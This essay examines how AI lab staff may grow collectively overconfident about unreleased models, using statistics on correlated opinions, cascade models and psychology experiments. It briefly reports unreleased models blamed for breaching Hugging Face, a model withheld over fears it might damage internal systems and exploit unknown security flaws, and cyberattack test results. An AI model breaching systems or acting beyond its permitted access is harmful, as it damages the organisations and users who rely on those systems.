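# Collective overconfidence inside an AI lab about a model it has not released

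## Unreleased models and the meaning of collective overconfidence

Before an AI developer releases a model, its own staff use it, usually for weeks and sometimes for many months. During this unreleased model period, the insiders (the staff with access) form opinions about what the model can do and how it will affect the world. They do so largely by talking to one another, because almost nobody else can try the model. Collective overconfidence occurs when members of a group become surer of a claim than their evidence allows because they influence one another. The usual corrective is outside feedback, meaning judgement of the model or its outputs by people who do not share the insiders' evidence, incentives or conversations. Insiders get little of this feedback before release. No published study appears to have followed the beliefs of a lab's staff through such a period, so much of the argument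 has to rest on research into other groups and on the public record of particular models.

### The dispute of November 2026

*AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026), published by the news site Axios on 24 November 2026, described a dispute inside Anthropic and OpenAI, the developers of Claude and ChatGPT. More than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates told Mills that the companies' strongest internal models far exceed anything on sale, and that many employees no longer believe the companies can release them safely.

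These people disagree about what to do. Some insiders think researchers can fix the problem. Others doubt it and want the companies to stop training new models. Another proposal is to keep future frontier models (the most capable of their time) inside the companies and give outsiders only products built on them. Several employees also told Mills that executives have lost touch with how severe the risks are, and some fear that executives will put profit before safety.

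An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements, which could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe" and that the company might hold back even to its own disadvantage. The spokesperson added that Anthropic had already delayed the pretraining (the first, longest phase of training) of a recent model to allow for more security. In the replies Mills quotes, neither spokesperson disputed that staff have these fears.

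Two dozen sources, though a lot for a news story, are very few for measuring opinion. Mills gives no figure for the share of staff who hold each view, and some of the sources work outside the two companies. It is also unclear how many sources formed their view by using the models rather than by listening to colleagues who had. If most relied on colleagues, two dozen alarmed people might represent only a handful of separate observations.

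### Why developers hold models back

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, according to OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, and released it about seven months later, in March 2023. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) attributes the interval to preparation for a safer launch. The reasoning model o1 took longer to release. In *How useful is the information you get*, a post on the AI safety group Redwood Research's blog, Buck writes that o1 was secret for ten months, from November 2023, when it already existed under the name Q*, to September 2024.

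Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026. The public learned of the model from a leak, which Nolan (2026) reported in the magazine Fortune on 26 March, in *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities*. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) announced the model on 7 April, six weeks after staff began using it, but only a limited set of partner organisations got access, for defensive security work.

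The research models of autumn 2026 have no release date yet. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026), posted on 10 August, presents a result from an unreleased research version of Claude. Mills reports that in late November the research version that had since helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, was also unreleased, as was an OpenAI model that had helped to generate proofs for hundreds of mathematical problems. Outsiders know these models only through their published results. Some models may never be released. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) distinguishes models that a developer uses first and releases later from models that it keeps to itself for their whole lifetime.

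Safety testing is the reason developers most readily give for holding back a model, and it can start before most of the staff have access. Anthropic held Mythos Preview back for a 24-hour internal review, the company's first of this kind, because it worried that the model might damage internal systems. Cost is another reason, and the leaked draft announcement that Nolan read described Mythos as expensive to run and not yet ready for general release. Anthropic withheld the model largely because it could find and exploit unknown security flaws in major operating systems and browsers.

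Competition can shorten or lengthen the time a model stays unreleased. Buck argues that rivals push developers to release quickly, so no company could now easily hold back a leading model for seven months, but that a company far enough ahead could wait and use the model to speed up its own research. Release also helps rivals, who can train their own models on the released model's outputs (distillation). *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews in which 20 researchers clearly addressed whether labs would release models capable of AI research. Half expected labs to keep such models internal, and only 20% expected public release. The sample is small and the answers are forecasts, but they suggest that people in the field don't expect periods of internal-only use to disappear.

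### Who can see what

People outside a lab may have some access to a model before its release. OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to probe GPT-4 in August 2022 and worked with more than 50. The company acknowledged that the way it chose them probably favoured risks already on the minds of academics and AI firms. The testers were less independent in outlook than their outside employment suggests. Anthropic also gave government bodies and other external testers access to Mythos Preview before announcing it.

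Employees within a company do not all see the same things. Buck thinks that being a technical employee closes more than half of the information gap between a well-connected outside researcher and the chief executive, but this still leaves a good deal that the employee does not know. Staff also know little about rivals' unreleased models, and their knowledge of their own company's models may be less systematic than outsiders imagine. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) speculates that developers may assess internal systems less thoroughly than public ones, in which case staff would discover faults mainly by running into them.

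People outside the lab have very little evidence about an unreleased model. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, note that a released model generates user reports, independent research, press coverage and scrutiny by competitors. An internal model generates none of these, and information comes out only when the company chooses. Kwon and Casper add that staff often work with "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, so insiders' impressions may be of a different system from the one the public later uses. California's law on frontier AI requires developers to send the state quarterly summaries of the risks from internal use, but not the underlying test data. The public relies on rumour, and Axios' *We're waiting for AI models like they're Taylor Swift albums* describes how it spreads. A larger account repeats a leaker's post, writers and investors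 add speculation, and the result circulates as news, which is sometimes wrong.

Companies have real reasons for secrecy. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) accept that disclosure can expose research strategy, alert competitors to a new training run long before release, or help attackers bypass safeguards. They think public summaries and fuller reports to trusted third parties would address most of these problems. For now, the safety researchers Buck knows inside the labs usually share only what their employers would approve of. Those who share more may not be legally protected. According to Kwon and Casper, California's law protects some whistleblowers, but New York's does not.

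An insider can often say publicly that an unreleased model frightens them but cannot show the transcript that caused the fear. Outsiders therefore hear the conclusion without the evidence, as do many of the insider's colleagues if the company divides information between teams.

### Credence, calibration and the weight of evidence

A credence is the probability a person assigns to a claim, from 0 to 100%. A person is well calibrated if their credences match outcomes, so that about 80% of the claims they hold at 80% turn out true. Calibration is a property of many judgements together, because a credence of 80% in a single claim about one model is compatible with that claim turning out either true or false.

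How far a piece of evidence should move a credence depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. The rule is simplest in odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

Suppose an engineer has 20% credence, or odds of 1 to 4, that a new model can carry out a month-long research project unaided. The engineer then watches the model finish a hard part of such a project, and judges this three times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. The odds become 3 to 4, or about 43%. The demonstration has more than doubled the engineer's credence, but the claim is still more likely false than true. To get from 20% to 80%, or odds of 4 to 1, the engineer would need evidence that is 16 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false.

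The ratio also depends on how the evidence was selected. If colleagues tried fifty tasks and shared only the best result, a good result was likely either way, and the ratio falls towards 1. Anthropic's document on Mythos Preview has an "Impressions" section of outputs that staff found particularly striking or amusing. Anthropic is open about that selection, but a colleague who forwards a striking transcript may not say how many other tasks were tried.

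### Two tests for collective overconfidence

A group is collectively overconfident about a claim if its members are more confident in it than the group's evidence supports, and would be less confident if they had the same evidence but had not talked to each other.

Suppose a team of ten people in the engineer's position have all watched the same demonstration and seen no other evidence, and after a month of conversation each has a credence of 80%. The demonstration justifies a factor of 3, but their credence implies a factor of 16. The team therefore meets the first condition, because no observation accounts for the remaining factor of more than five.

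The second condition needs more care because members often share evidence by talking. If one has seen the model fail and another has seen it succeed, both should revise their estimates after comparing notes. A fair test compares the group with an imaginary copy whose members each receive every test result and transcript, including the failures, but never learn what anyone else concluded. If the copy would settle at 43%, conversation accounts for the difference between that and the real group's 80%. If the copy would also reach 80%, the cause is not conversation but a shared habit of misreading demonstrations, which is perhaps common among people who chose to work on AI.

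Neither test is easy to apply to a real lab. Reasonable people start from different credences and judge likelihood ratios differently, so "what the evidence supports" is a range, and only credences well outside it clearly fail. The imaginary twin can't be observed, but a company could approximate it by asking staff to write down their credences before they discuss a new model and again afterwards.

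*The Trouble with Overconfidence* (2008), by Don Moore and Paul Healy, distinguishes three kinds of overconfidence. Overestimation is thinking that one performed better than one did. Overplacement is overrating one's performance relative to others'. Overprecision is being too sure that one's beliefs are correct. People can show one kind without the others. On hard tasks, Moore and Healy found, people tend to overestimate their own scores and yet wrongly believe that they did worse than others.

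Collective overconfidence, as defined here, is a form of overprecision, since it concerns how sure people are. They may be too sure of an estimate ("the model can do this") or a placement ("we are far ahead"). Placement claims are especially risky before a model is released. The leaked Anthropic draft described Mythos as far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities, but Anthropic's staff could compare it only with the models they knew about, and rivals have unreleased models too.

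### What it is not

The two tests, together with the question whether people mean what they say, separate collective overconfidence from its neighbours.

| State of affairs | Do they believe it? | Is credence above the evidence? | Would it be lower without the talk? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insincere hype | No | Only the stated credence is | Does not apply |
| Individual overconfidence | Yes | Yes | No |
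| Justified insider confidence | Yes | No | Possibly |
| Collective overconfidence | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Shared delusion | Yes | Yes, and the belief is false and resists correction | Yes |

Outsiders tend to suspect hype first. 刘 (2026), in *模型太强而不敢发布”？*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, followed up the Axios story by asking "warning or marketing?" and noted that some of the public take such warnings for boasting. However, when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quoted Coxon as saying that the fear was real, and that executives and senior researchers who sound measured in the press express it in private. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company, publicly agreed. If they are right, the public statements understate what people at the lab privately believe, which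 is the opposite of hype. But both belong to the group whose beliefs are in question, and their testimony is evidence only that those beliefs are sincere, so the group could still be overconfident.

From outside, justified confidence among insiders looks the same as overconfidence. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Researcher Claims to Solve Riemann Problem With Claude* (2026) reports that the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge wrote to the company's chief executive on a Sunday night in November 2026 to ask about announcing a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and published it that Friday. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a comment by the AI risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky that forecasters at about that time still expected a proof around 2035. For those few days, Alpöge's credence was far out of line with informed outside opinion, and he was right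 because he had the proof.

Delusion is a much stronger charge than overconfidence. Someone who is 80% confident when the evidence supports 43% may drop to 30% after a bad test result, whereas a deluded person would not. Groupthink, the psychologist Irving Janis's term for a cohesive group putting agreement ahead of realistic appraisal, is one proposed cause of collective overconfidence rather than a synonym for it.

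### When the group is right, and when it is afraid

A group can be overconfident and turn out right. In August 2026, when Anthropic published its research model's progress on a problem related to the Riemann hypothesis, the company wrote that it did not expect the techniques involved to lead to a proof of the hypothesis. If a team there had nonetheless talked itself into 95% confidence that Claude would prove the hypothesis by Christmas, its prediction would have come true in November, but that would not have shown that the evidence available in August supported 95%.

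One correct prediction is only weak evidence that the team's 95% confidence was warranted. If the alternative is that the evidence warranted 43%, the likelihood ratio is about 2.2. Twenty such claims would make the difference clear, since about nineteen would come true at 95% and about nine at 43%. Labs seldom publish twenty comparable predictions with credences attached, so outsiders tend to judge them on one or two memorable successes.

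Alarm is the other hard case. A 90% credence that a model is too dangerous to release can exceed what the evidence supports as easily as a 90% credence that it will cure cancer, although "overconfident" usually suggests optimism. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes Leo Gao, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, who compared the coming "intelligence explosion" to a runaway nuclear chain reaction. The Yicai article cites the commentator Andrew Curran, who says that many lab insiders he knows went from uniform optimism to silence after June. Mutual influence would produce such a sudden change in mood, but so would shared bad news. The same Axios article covers one piece of bad news, a breach of the AI company Hugging Face, which Mills blames on unreleased models and which led OpenAI to pause its own training.

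Caution is also easy to mistake for confidence that a disaster will happen. Someone who thinks a disaster is only 5% likely may reasonably want to delay a release if the disaster would be bad enough. Support for a pause is therefore weak evidence of how sure its supporters are, and an outsider needs more evidence to conclude that they are overconfident.

### Four kinds of claim

Insiders make several kinds of claim about a model, often in one breath, and outsiders cannot check them all equally well.

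Claims about what a model can do are the easiest to check. Alpöge's proof ran to 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that independent mathematicians verified it with several proof-checkers the day after the announcement. They did not need access to the model. Few capabilities produce something that outsiders can check so easily. Testing a claim that a model is a reliable research colleague requires many trials on tasks that the company did not pick. Even for the proof, checking the code does not reveal how much the human contributed.

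It is harder to establish how much a capability matters than whether a particular result is correct. Everyone could agree within a day or so that the proof was correct. Yudkowsky went on to argue that the methods behind it should generalise to anything one can definitely test, including the improvement of AI itself. A proof-checker cannot test that claim. The evidence would be similar gains in other fields, which take time to appear and which people will attribute to different causes.

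Claims about how soon effects will come can in principle be checked by waiting, if they state a date and an event. Many insiders' statements include neither. The Yicai article reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in November 2026 of an avalanche of basic advances in deep learning that could begin as early as 2027. Because of the words "could" and "as early as", an uneventful 2027 would not refute the statement. Coxon's warning that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade has a date, but nobody would be alive to confirm it if it came true.

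Danger is the hardest of the four to judge, since it depends on who would use the model, what safeguards it has, and how well prepared the defenders are. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* describes tests by the UK's AI Security Institute in which OpenAI's GPT-5.5 came close to Mythos at carrying out a cyberattack. OpenAI had released GPT-5.5 while Anthropic was still withholding Mythos, and it is impossible to tell from the test scores which decision was right. Withholding a model also removes the most direct evidence of whether it was too dangerous to release. But even if a company releases the model and nothing terrible happens, the safeguards may have worked or the danger may have been small all along.

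## When many opinions rest on the same evidence

An insider who is unsure whether a new model is a breakthrough, or whether it is dangerous, can sensibly ask how many colleagues think so, since they often know things the insider doesn't. But their agreement is much weaker evidence if they all formed their opinions by watching the same thing.

Suppose a policy analyst at a lab starts with 1% credence, or odds of 1 to 99, that a new model can design a working drug unaided. A research team then stages a demonstration that is three times as likely to succeed if the claim is true as if it is false. Its success should raise the odds to 3 to 99, or about 3%. The analyst missed the demonstration but hears about it from five impressed colleagues who watched it. If the analyst counts each reaction as new evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3, they multiply the odds by 3 five times and reach 243 to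 99, or 71%.

That figure would be right if the five colleagues had watched five unrelated demonstrations, but they all watched the same one, so the analyst should stay near 3%. Their reactions can add a little, because a chemist among them may know whether the task was hard, which the analyst does not. But the chemist's knowledge only changes how much that one demonstration is worth as evidence, and agreement from the other four does not add four more demonstrations. The analyst's mistake is to treat opinions that share a source as if they were independent, which economists call correlation neglect.

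### How many separate opinions a group holds

Real opinions are seldom either fully independent or mere copies of one another. Statisticians describe the overlap with a correlation, r, which is 0 if people's errors are unrelated and 1 if everyone makes the same error. Suppose n people estimate the same quantity, their errors have the same typical size, and every pair of errors has the correlation r. The average of their estimates is then as accurate as the average of this many independent ones:

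n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

The formula comes from the variance of an average, which measures how far the average tends to be from the truth. When errors are independent, this variance is that of a single estimate divided by n, because errors in opposite directions cancel. Shared errors do not cancel, so they multiply the variance of the average by 1 + (n − 1)r. Fifty people with r = 0.5 are therefore worth 50 / 25.5, or about two independent opinions.

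| People | r = 0.01 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.8 | 3.6 | 1.7 |
| 50 | 34 | 8.5 | 2.0 |
| 1,100 | 92 | 9.9 | 2.0 |

Adding people soon stops helping, because the equivalent number of independent opinions can never exceed 1/r, where r is the correlation between any two people's errors. At r = 0.5, the opinions of ten thousand employees provide no more information than two independent opinions.

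Opinions inside a lab are likely to be somewhat correlated, because staff see the same internal test scores, share the same transcripts and have often had similar training. But they also try the model on different tasks, which lowers r. Nobody appears to have measured r among a lab's staff, so the table shows only how much the result depends on it.

### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

On 28 July 2026, staff of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and several smaller developers published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". That evening, the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) copied the list of signatories in *Pacing the Frontier*. The list had 1,134 entries, 267 of them anonymous. Of the total, 533 were from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. By 2 August, Willison (2026) gave the total as 1,324.

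If the errors of 1,100 signatories had a correlation of 0.1, their agreement would be worth about 10 independent opinions. At 0.01, it would be worth about 92. Both correlations are assumptions, and the true one is unknown.

There is a case for a low value, because the companies' staff use different unreleased models and so have seen at least partly different evidence at work. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, quotes Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, an AI watchdog, who finds it striking that staff of such bitter rivals agree. Geoff Penington, an OpenAI signatory, gave a reason that sounds like first-hand experience. He used to wish that big improvements in training were easier to find, and now half wishes they were harder.

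But the signatories also had much in common. Shortly before the letter, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models, one of them unreleased, were behind the Hugging Face breach. Nolan reports that this caused alarm inside and outside the labs. Signatories whom that incident persuaded were relying on the same evidence, so working at different companies makes their opinions only slightly more independent.

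The formula fits the letter imperfectly, because it applies to estimates of a quantity and the letter states a policy preference. The signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing AI development, but they do not ask any company to slow down now. The preamble refers to a "real risk" that AI progress will outrun human understanding and control, but gives no probability.

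The signatories differ widely on whether a slowdown is needed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, quotes Dean Ball of OpenAI, who does not know whether a slowdown will ever be necessary but wants a plan for one. Leo Gao, also of OpenAI, thinks people must coordinate a slowdown to survive. Mowshowitz, who supports the letter, thinks its phrase about "emerging risks" is deliberately ambiguous so that people with different fears can all sign.

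The signers were also a small minority. Mowshowitz reproduces a count by Andrew Trask, who compared the 1,095 signatures with LinkedIn's staff numbers for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind and calculated that 4% of staff had signed overall, ranging from 9.8% at Anthropic to 1.9% at Google. The others may not have signed because they disagreed, feared for their jobs or never saw the letter. The letter is good evidence that many insiders, some of them very senior, want the option of a slowdown, but it is poor evidence of how probable they think a disaster is and even poorer evidence of how probable one is.

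### Do people notice that reports overlap?

In *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, the economists Enke and Zimmermann (2013) tested whether people routinely correct for shared sources. Their 140 participants, mostly students in Bonn, had to guess how many items an imaginary container held. Four computers, A to D, each produced an unbiased but noisy estimate. One group received all four estimates directly. The other group received A's estimate directly, along with reports from three intermediaries, each of which averaged A's estimate with that of a different computer (B, C or D).

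In one round the computers produced 12, 9, 10 and 0. The first group saw those numbers, whose average is 7.75. The second group saw 12, 10.5, 11 and 6. Since participants knew A's number and the rule, they could work out the original numbers. An intermediary that reported 6 must have averaged 12 with 0. Someone who averaged the four reports would get 9.88 instead of 7.75, because A's estimate would count for five eighths of the answer rather than a quarter.

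The median guess was 7.95 in the first group and 9.2 in the second. In all ten such rounds, the second group's median was off in the direction that double-counting predicts, and the difference between the groups was statistically significant in nine. The container in the round above held 10 items, so double-counting happened to bring people closer to the truth, but on average it cost them money.

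The published version of the study (2019) used a larger sample. In its appendix, Enke and Zimmermann score each participant from 0 (corrects fully for the overlap) to 1 (takes every report at face value). The median was 0.68 with overlapping reports and 0.05 with separate ones. Tripling the reward for accuracy barely changed the median for overlapping reports, which was then 0.65. When the researchers divided participants statistically into two types, about 17% corrected almost perfectly and the rest hardly corrected at all.

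When Enke and Zimmermann (2019) made the task simpler, though, the median fell to zero. They conclude that complexity matters a great deal. People can allow for a shared source when they notice it and the arithmetic is easy.

These participants had a diagram of who reported to whom, and control questions checked that they understood it. Insiders at a lab have no such diagram. An engineer who hears praise for a model from four teams may not know that all four read the same transcript. However, the 2013 experiment linked the error to lower cognitive ability, and AI researchers may be better than most people at spotting it. The experiments also measured people's estimates but not how sure they were, so they didn't test whether people who double-count are overconfident too. Enke and Zimmermann's theory implies that they will be, since they think they have more separate information than they do.

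### Repetition and the well-connected colleague

The participants in Bonn received each report once. In an office, people hear the same opinion repeatedly, often from colleagues who picked it up from one another. In *Persuasion bias, social influence, and uni-dimensional opinions*, DeMarzo, Vayanos and Zwiebel (2003) model people who talk through a social network and do not allow for this repetition, a failure they call persuasion bias. In their model, a person's influence on the group depends on how well connected they are as well as how accurate they are.

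In a small example, ten colleagues start with equally reliable first impressions of a new model. One of them, a team lead, talks to the other nine, who talk only to the lead. Each day, everyone adopts the average of their own current opinion and the opinions they hear. The group ends up agreeing, and the lead's first impression makes up about 36% of the shared view, though it was only a tenth of the evidence. If the lead saw an unusually good demonstration on the first day, it raises everyone's final opinion of the model much more than it should.

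The same model predicts that opinions on separate questions will come to line up along a single spectrum. In a lab, staff who rate an unreleased AI's abilities highly might also come to expect large effects soon and to see great danger, although each of these claims needs its own evidence. An outsider could easily mistake such consistent views for well-supported ones.

Experimental support for the model is mixed. Corazzini, Pavesi and colleagues (2012), in *Influential listeners*, had participants communicate repeatedly through a network and found that their influence depended on how many others they listened to as well as how many listened to them. They treat persuasion bias as an extreme case of a more general rule. If they are right, the team lead in the example is influential partly because the lead listens to all nine colleagues, so the lead's view contains some of their evidence.

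### Why a large majority can still be wrong

In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet proved the jury theorem, which gives a reason to trust large groups. As *Conformity in Scientific Networks* (Weatherall and O'Connor, 2018) summarises it, a majority vote becomes more accurate as the group grows, provided that the opinions are independent and each is more than 50% likely to be right. If each person is right 60% of the time, a majority vote among 11 people is right about 75% of the time, and one among 101 people about 98%.

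Now suppose that all 101 work at a lab and judge a new model by one internal benchmark. The benchmark has an 80% chance of being sound. Otherwise it misleads, perhaps because the answers leaked into the training data. Each person reads the situation correctly 70% of the time if the benchmark is sound and 20% of the time if it misleads, so each is still right 60% of the time overall. But the majority is almost always right when the benchmark is sound and almost always wrong when it misleads. It is therefore right about 80% of the time, and hiring another thousand people would not change that.

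The philosophers Franz Dietrich and Kai Spiekermann have developed this objection to the theorem. When voters' errors have common causes, the majority's chance of being right approaches, as the number of voters grows, the chance that the shared evidence points the right way, which is usually well short of certainty. An observer who knows only that 70 of the 101 staff agree, and who assumes that they judged independently, will be far too sure that they are right. The remedy is a second benchmark with different faults, or people who use different evidence, because no number of extra votes based on the same evidence can correct its faults.

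### How a cascade forms

In the examples so far, the staff shared their evidence from the start. Opinions can also become dependent when everyone has separate evidence but reveals only a conclusion. Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch modeled this in 1992 as an information cascade, in which a run of people follow earlier choices and so stop revealing what they themselves know. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) sets out a simple version of the model that translates easily to a lab.

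Staff try a new model one at a time to decide whether it is a real advance. At the start, yes and no are equally likely. Each person forms a private impression, which is right two times in three, and then posts only "yes" or "no" on an internal channel. Everyone is trying to be right rather than to fit in.

- Ann goes first and posts her own impression.
- Bob can tell from Ann's post what her impression was. If his agrees, he posts the same. If it differs, the two cancel out, and he tosses a coin.
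- Carol sees two posts. If they differ, they cancel out and she is in Ann's position. If both are "yes", she knows that Ann's impression was favourable and that Bob's probably was. Two yeses come up five times in nine if the model is a real advance and two times in nine if it is not, so the odds are 5 to 2 in favour. An unfavourable impression of her own would halve them to 5 to 4, still in favour. Carol therefore posts "yes" whatever she saw.
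- Dan knows that Carol would have posted "yes" in any case, so he learns nothing from her post. He is in exactly her position and posts "yes" too, as does everyone after him.

Each fresh pair of posts has a 5/9 chance of both being right, a 2/9 chance of both being wrong, and a 2/9 chance of splitting. After a split the process starts again, so eventually a pair agrees. The cascade that follows is wrong about 29% of the time (2/7), compared with 33% for one person working alone. A channel with a thousand posts is therefore barely more reliable than the first person to post in it. If those thousand people had posted their own impressions instead, the channel would almost certainly have settled the question.

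A cascade can be wrong without anyone in it being overconfident. Carol and Dan know that the posts before theirs justify odds of only 5 to 2, or 71%, and a cascade is right 71% of the time, so they are well calibrated. Overconfidence arises from correlation neglect, when someone reads the channel and treats every post as a separate impression. Ten yeses produced by a cascade would then seem to justify odds of 1,024 to 1.

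If the others know that Ann's judgement is even slightly better than theirs, Bob defers to her at once, and the whole channel's opinion rests on her impression alone. Bikhchandani and colleagues note that judges in the ancient Jewish high court voted in reverse order of seniority, which kept the senior judges from swaying the rest. In a lab, a chief scientist who posts first could do more harm to the group's judgement than one who posts last.

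Individual overconfidence can even help the group. Someone who overrates their own impression posts it regardless of what others think, which gives later readers new information. A team of overconfident people may therefore reach a better collective verdict than a team of modest ones, even if its members are individually less well calibrated.

Cascades are also fragile. Everyone in a cascade knows that it rests on little evidence, so a single piece of public news, even if it is no stronger than one person's impression, can be enough to make people use their own evidence again. This is one reason the mood in a lab could reverse within days.

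### What people do in the laboratory

The economists Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt tested the model in the 1990s. Participants privately drew balls from one of two urns without knowing which it was. The urns held different mixes of balls, so each draw pointed to the correct urn two times in three. Participants announced their guesses in turn and earned money for correct ones. When the early guesses leaned one way, cascades usually formed, and some led to the wrong urn.

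Later work suggests that people follow others less readily than the model assumes. Weizsäcker (2010), in *Do We Follow Others When We Should?*, pooled 13 such experiments. A participant who wants to maximise earnings should abandon their own signal as soon as it is more likely wrong than right. The average participant did so only when the odds that it was wrong exceeded 2 to 1. Most participants stuck to their own signal even when following others paid better.

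Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel (2012), in a comment on *Do We Follow Others when We Should?*, objected that Weizsäcker had estimated the quality of the signals from the data, although the experimenters had told participants what it was. Using the true values and a slightly different set of 30,683 decisions, they found the same tendency in a weaker form. When following others was the better choice, participants did so 60% of the time, compared with 44% in Weizsäcker's analysis, and earned 87% of what the best choices would have earned them. When trusting their own signal was the better choice, they did so 92% of the time.

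These results are compatible with the Bonn experiments, in which people gave repeated reports too much weight. The Bonn participants had no evidence of their own, whereas participants in the cascade experiments had just seen a private signal. Both errors may well occur in one company. Engineers who use a new model every day may discount what colleagues say about it, while staff in policy, sales or recruitment, who know it mostly by reputation, may treat each engineer's enthusiasm as independent evidence. If so, overconfidence from repeated reports would be worst among those who use the model least. No published research appears to have tested this in an AI lab.

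### Which lab settings resemble a cascade

The cascade model applies only when people decide in sequence, see earlier verdicts but not the reasons for them, and choose from a few options. An internal channel where staff post one-line verdicts on a new AI model meets all three conditions. So does a release review in which teams sign off one after another with a yes or a no. A public letter comes close. Anyone who signed "Pacing the Frontier" after its first day could see chief scientists' names on the list, and nobody could sign against it. But the 70 signatories who had left comments by the first evening did reveal some of their reasons.

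A cascade is much less likely when people give a percentage. Bikhchandani and colleagues explain that cascades do not arise if each person's choice shifts at least slightly with their own evidence. Carol would post 83% after a favourable impression and 56% after an unfavourable one, so Dan could tell which she had. Posting whole transcripts, including the failures, would reveal even more. If staff write down their forecasts before reading anyone else's, earlier forecasts cannot influence later ones.

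The setting least like a cascade is one where everyone can try the model as often as they like. Two yeses from Ann and Bob outweigh one bad experience of Carol's, but a second would bring the odds down to 5 to 8, and she would post "no". Early opinion about whether a model can fix a certain kind of software bug should therefore not last long among people who fix bugs with it every day. Their trials are not fully independent, though, if they all use the same few prompts. People who share data can also still be swayed by conformity. In Weatherall and O'Connor's simulations, scientists saw their neighbours' results directly, but a preference for acting as their neighbours did generally made an accurate consensus less likely.

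Many important claims about an unreleased model cannot be tested so easily. A month-long research run may use so much computing power that only one team can do it, and everyone else has to rely on that team's account. Engineers also cannot learn directly from using the model, however long they spend with it, whether it will transform the economy or help someone build a weapon. On those questions each person's own evidence is weak, so a few early opinions from respected colleagues can outweigh it.

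## How discussion among colleagues raises confidence

In several experiments, people became more confident in their views after discussing them, but no more likely to be right. A long conversation sometimes conveys more of what colleagues know than a one-word verdict on an internal channel, because they can give reasons, describe failures and question one another. None of the experiments involved an AI developer, and many of the participants were students answering quiz questions, so the results don't show how much discussion raises confidence at a lab.

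### Surer but no more accurate

Heath and Gonzalez (1995), in *Interaction with others increases decision confidence*, had people discuss a decision with others and then make it alone. Among people predicting sports results, discussion raised confidence but did not improve their predictions or their sense of which ones to trust. Confidence also rose among people considering dilemmas about how much risk to take. Even people whose discussion partners all disagreed with them often kept both their choice and their confidence in it.

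A rise in confidence after a unanimous objection is hard to explain if people talk in order to collect information. Heath and Gonzalez suggest that people build a case for a choice when they explain it to others, and are then persuaded by their own case. As a preliminary test, they asked people to build a case for their position without talking to anyone, and confidence rose again.

If stating an opinion repeatedly makes the speaker more confident in it, an engineer who tells five teams in one week why a new model is a breakthrough may grow surer each time, even if nobody replies. The effect would be strongest among those who explain the model most often, such as executives and the people who write its launch documents.

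Other experiments have found better results from discussion. In *Effects of dyadic work organization on realism in confidence judgments*, Allwood, Granhag and Strömwall review two in which students were less overconfident in pairs than when they answered the same questions alone. In a third, pairs were more confident than individuals but no worse calibrated. However, pairs' confidence matched their accuracy poorly when they treated one member as the expert, or when the conversation consisted only of one member arguing for the answer they chose. Both could easily happen at a demonstration where the lead developer explains why the result matters.

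Allwood and colleagues gave 80 two-choice questions to 120 students to test whether pairs would be better calibrated if each student thought alone first. One earlier experiment had suggested that they would, but Allwood and colleagues found no reliable improvement. Overconfidence increased when two students agreed on an answer and then each privately rated their confidence in it. Overconfidence might increase in the same way in a release review if a team agrees on a verdict and members then record their own confidence in it.

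### Confidence passes from person to person

People can also pick up confidence from others. In *The Social Transmission of Overconfidence*, Cheng, Anderson and colleagues tested this for overplacement, the belief that one ranks higher than one does. They asked 104 students to guess strangers' personalities from photographs and to estimate how well they had done compared with other students. Each student then worked on similar photographs with a randomly chosen partner for 15 minutes, before again estimating how well they had done on the first task alone.

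Before the two partners worked together, the degree to which one overrated themselves was not reliably related to the degree to which the other did. Afterwards, the correlation was 0.32. The partners had become more alike, but not necessarily more confident, since a modest partner could make an arrogant one less confident.

In a second experiment, 425 people guessed strangers' weights from photographs. Some first saw two guesses by a supposed earlier participant, whose accuracy was around the 25th percentile. This partner claimed to be at about the 90th percentile in one version and about the 27th in another. Participants could also see the partner's true rank, yet those whose partner claimed the 90th percentile overrated their own rank by 15 percentile points on average. Those whose partner claimed the 27th underrated theirs by 11 points, and people who saw no partner were about right.

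Cheng and colleagues then found that overconfidence spread to people who had never seen the boastful partner. They showed 255 new people real answers from that experiment. Those who saw answers from someone previously exposed to the partner overrated themselves by about 9 points, while the others rated themselves about right.

In a later study, the effect lasted for days and carried over to an unrelated task, which is harder to explain if a "90" on the screen simply put a high number in people's minds. According to The Psychologist, the British Psychological Society's magazine, students took on the confidence of people from their own university, but not that of outsiders such as members of a rival university's sports team.

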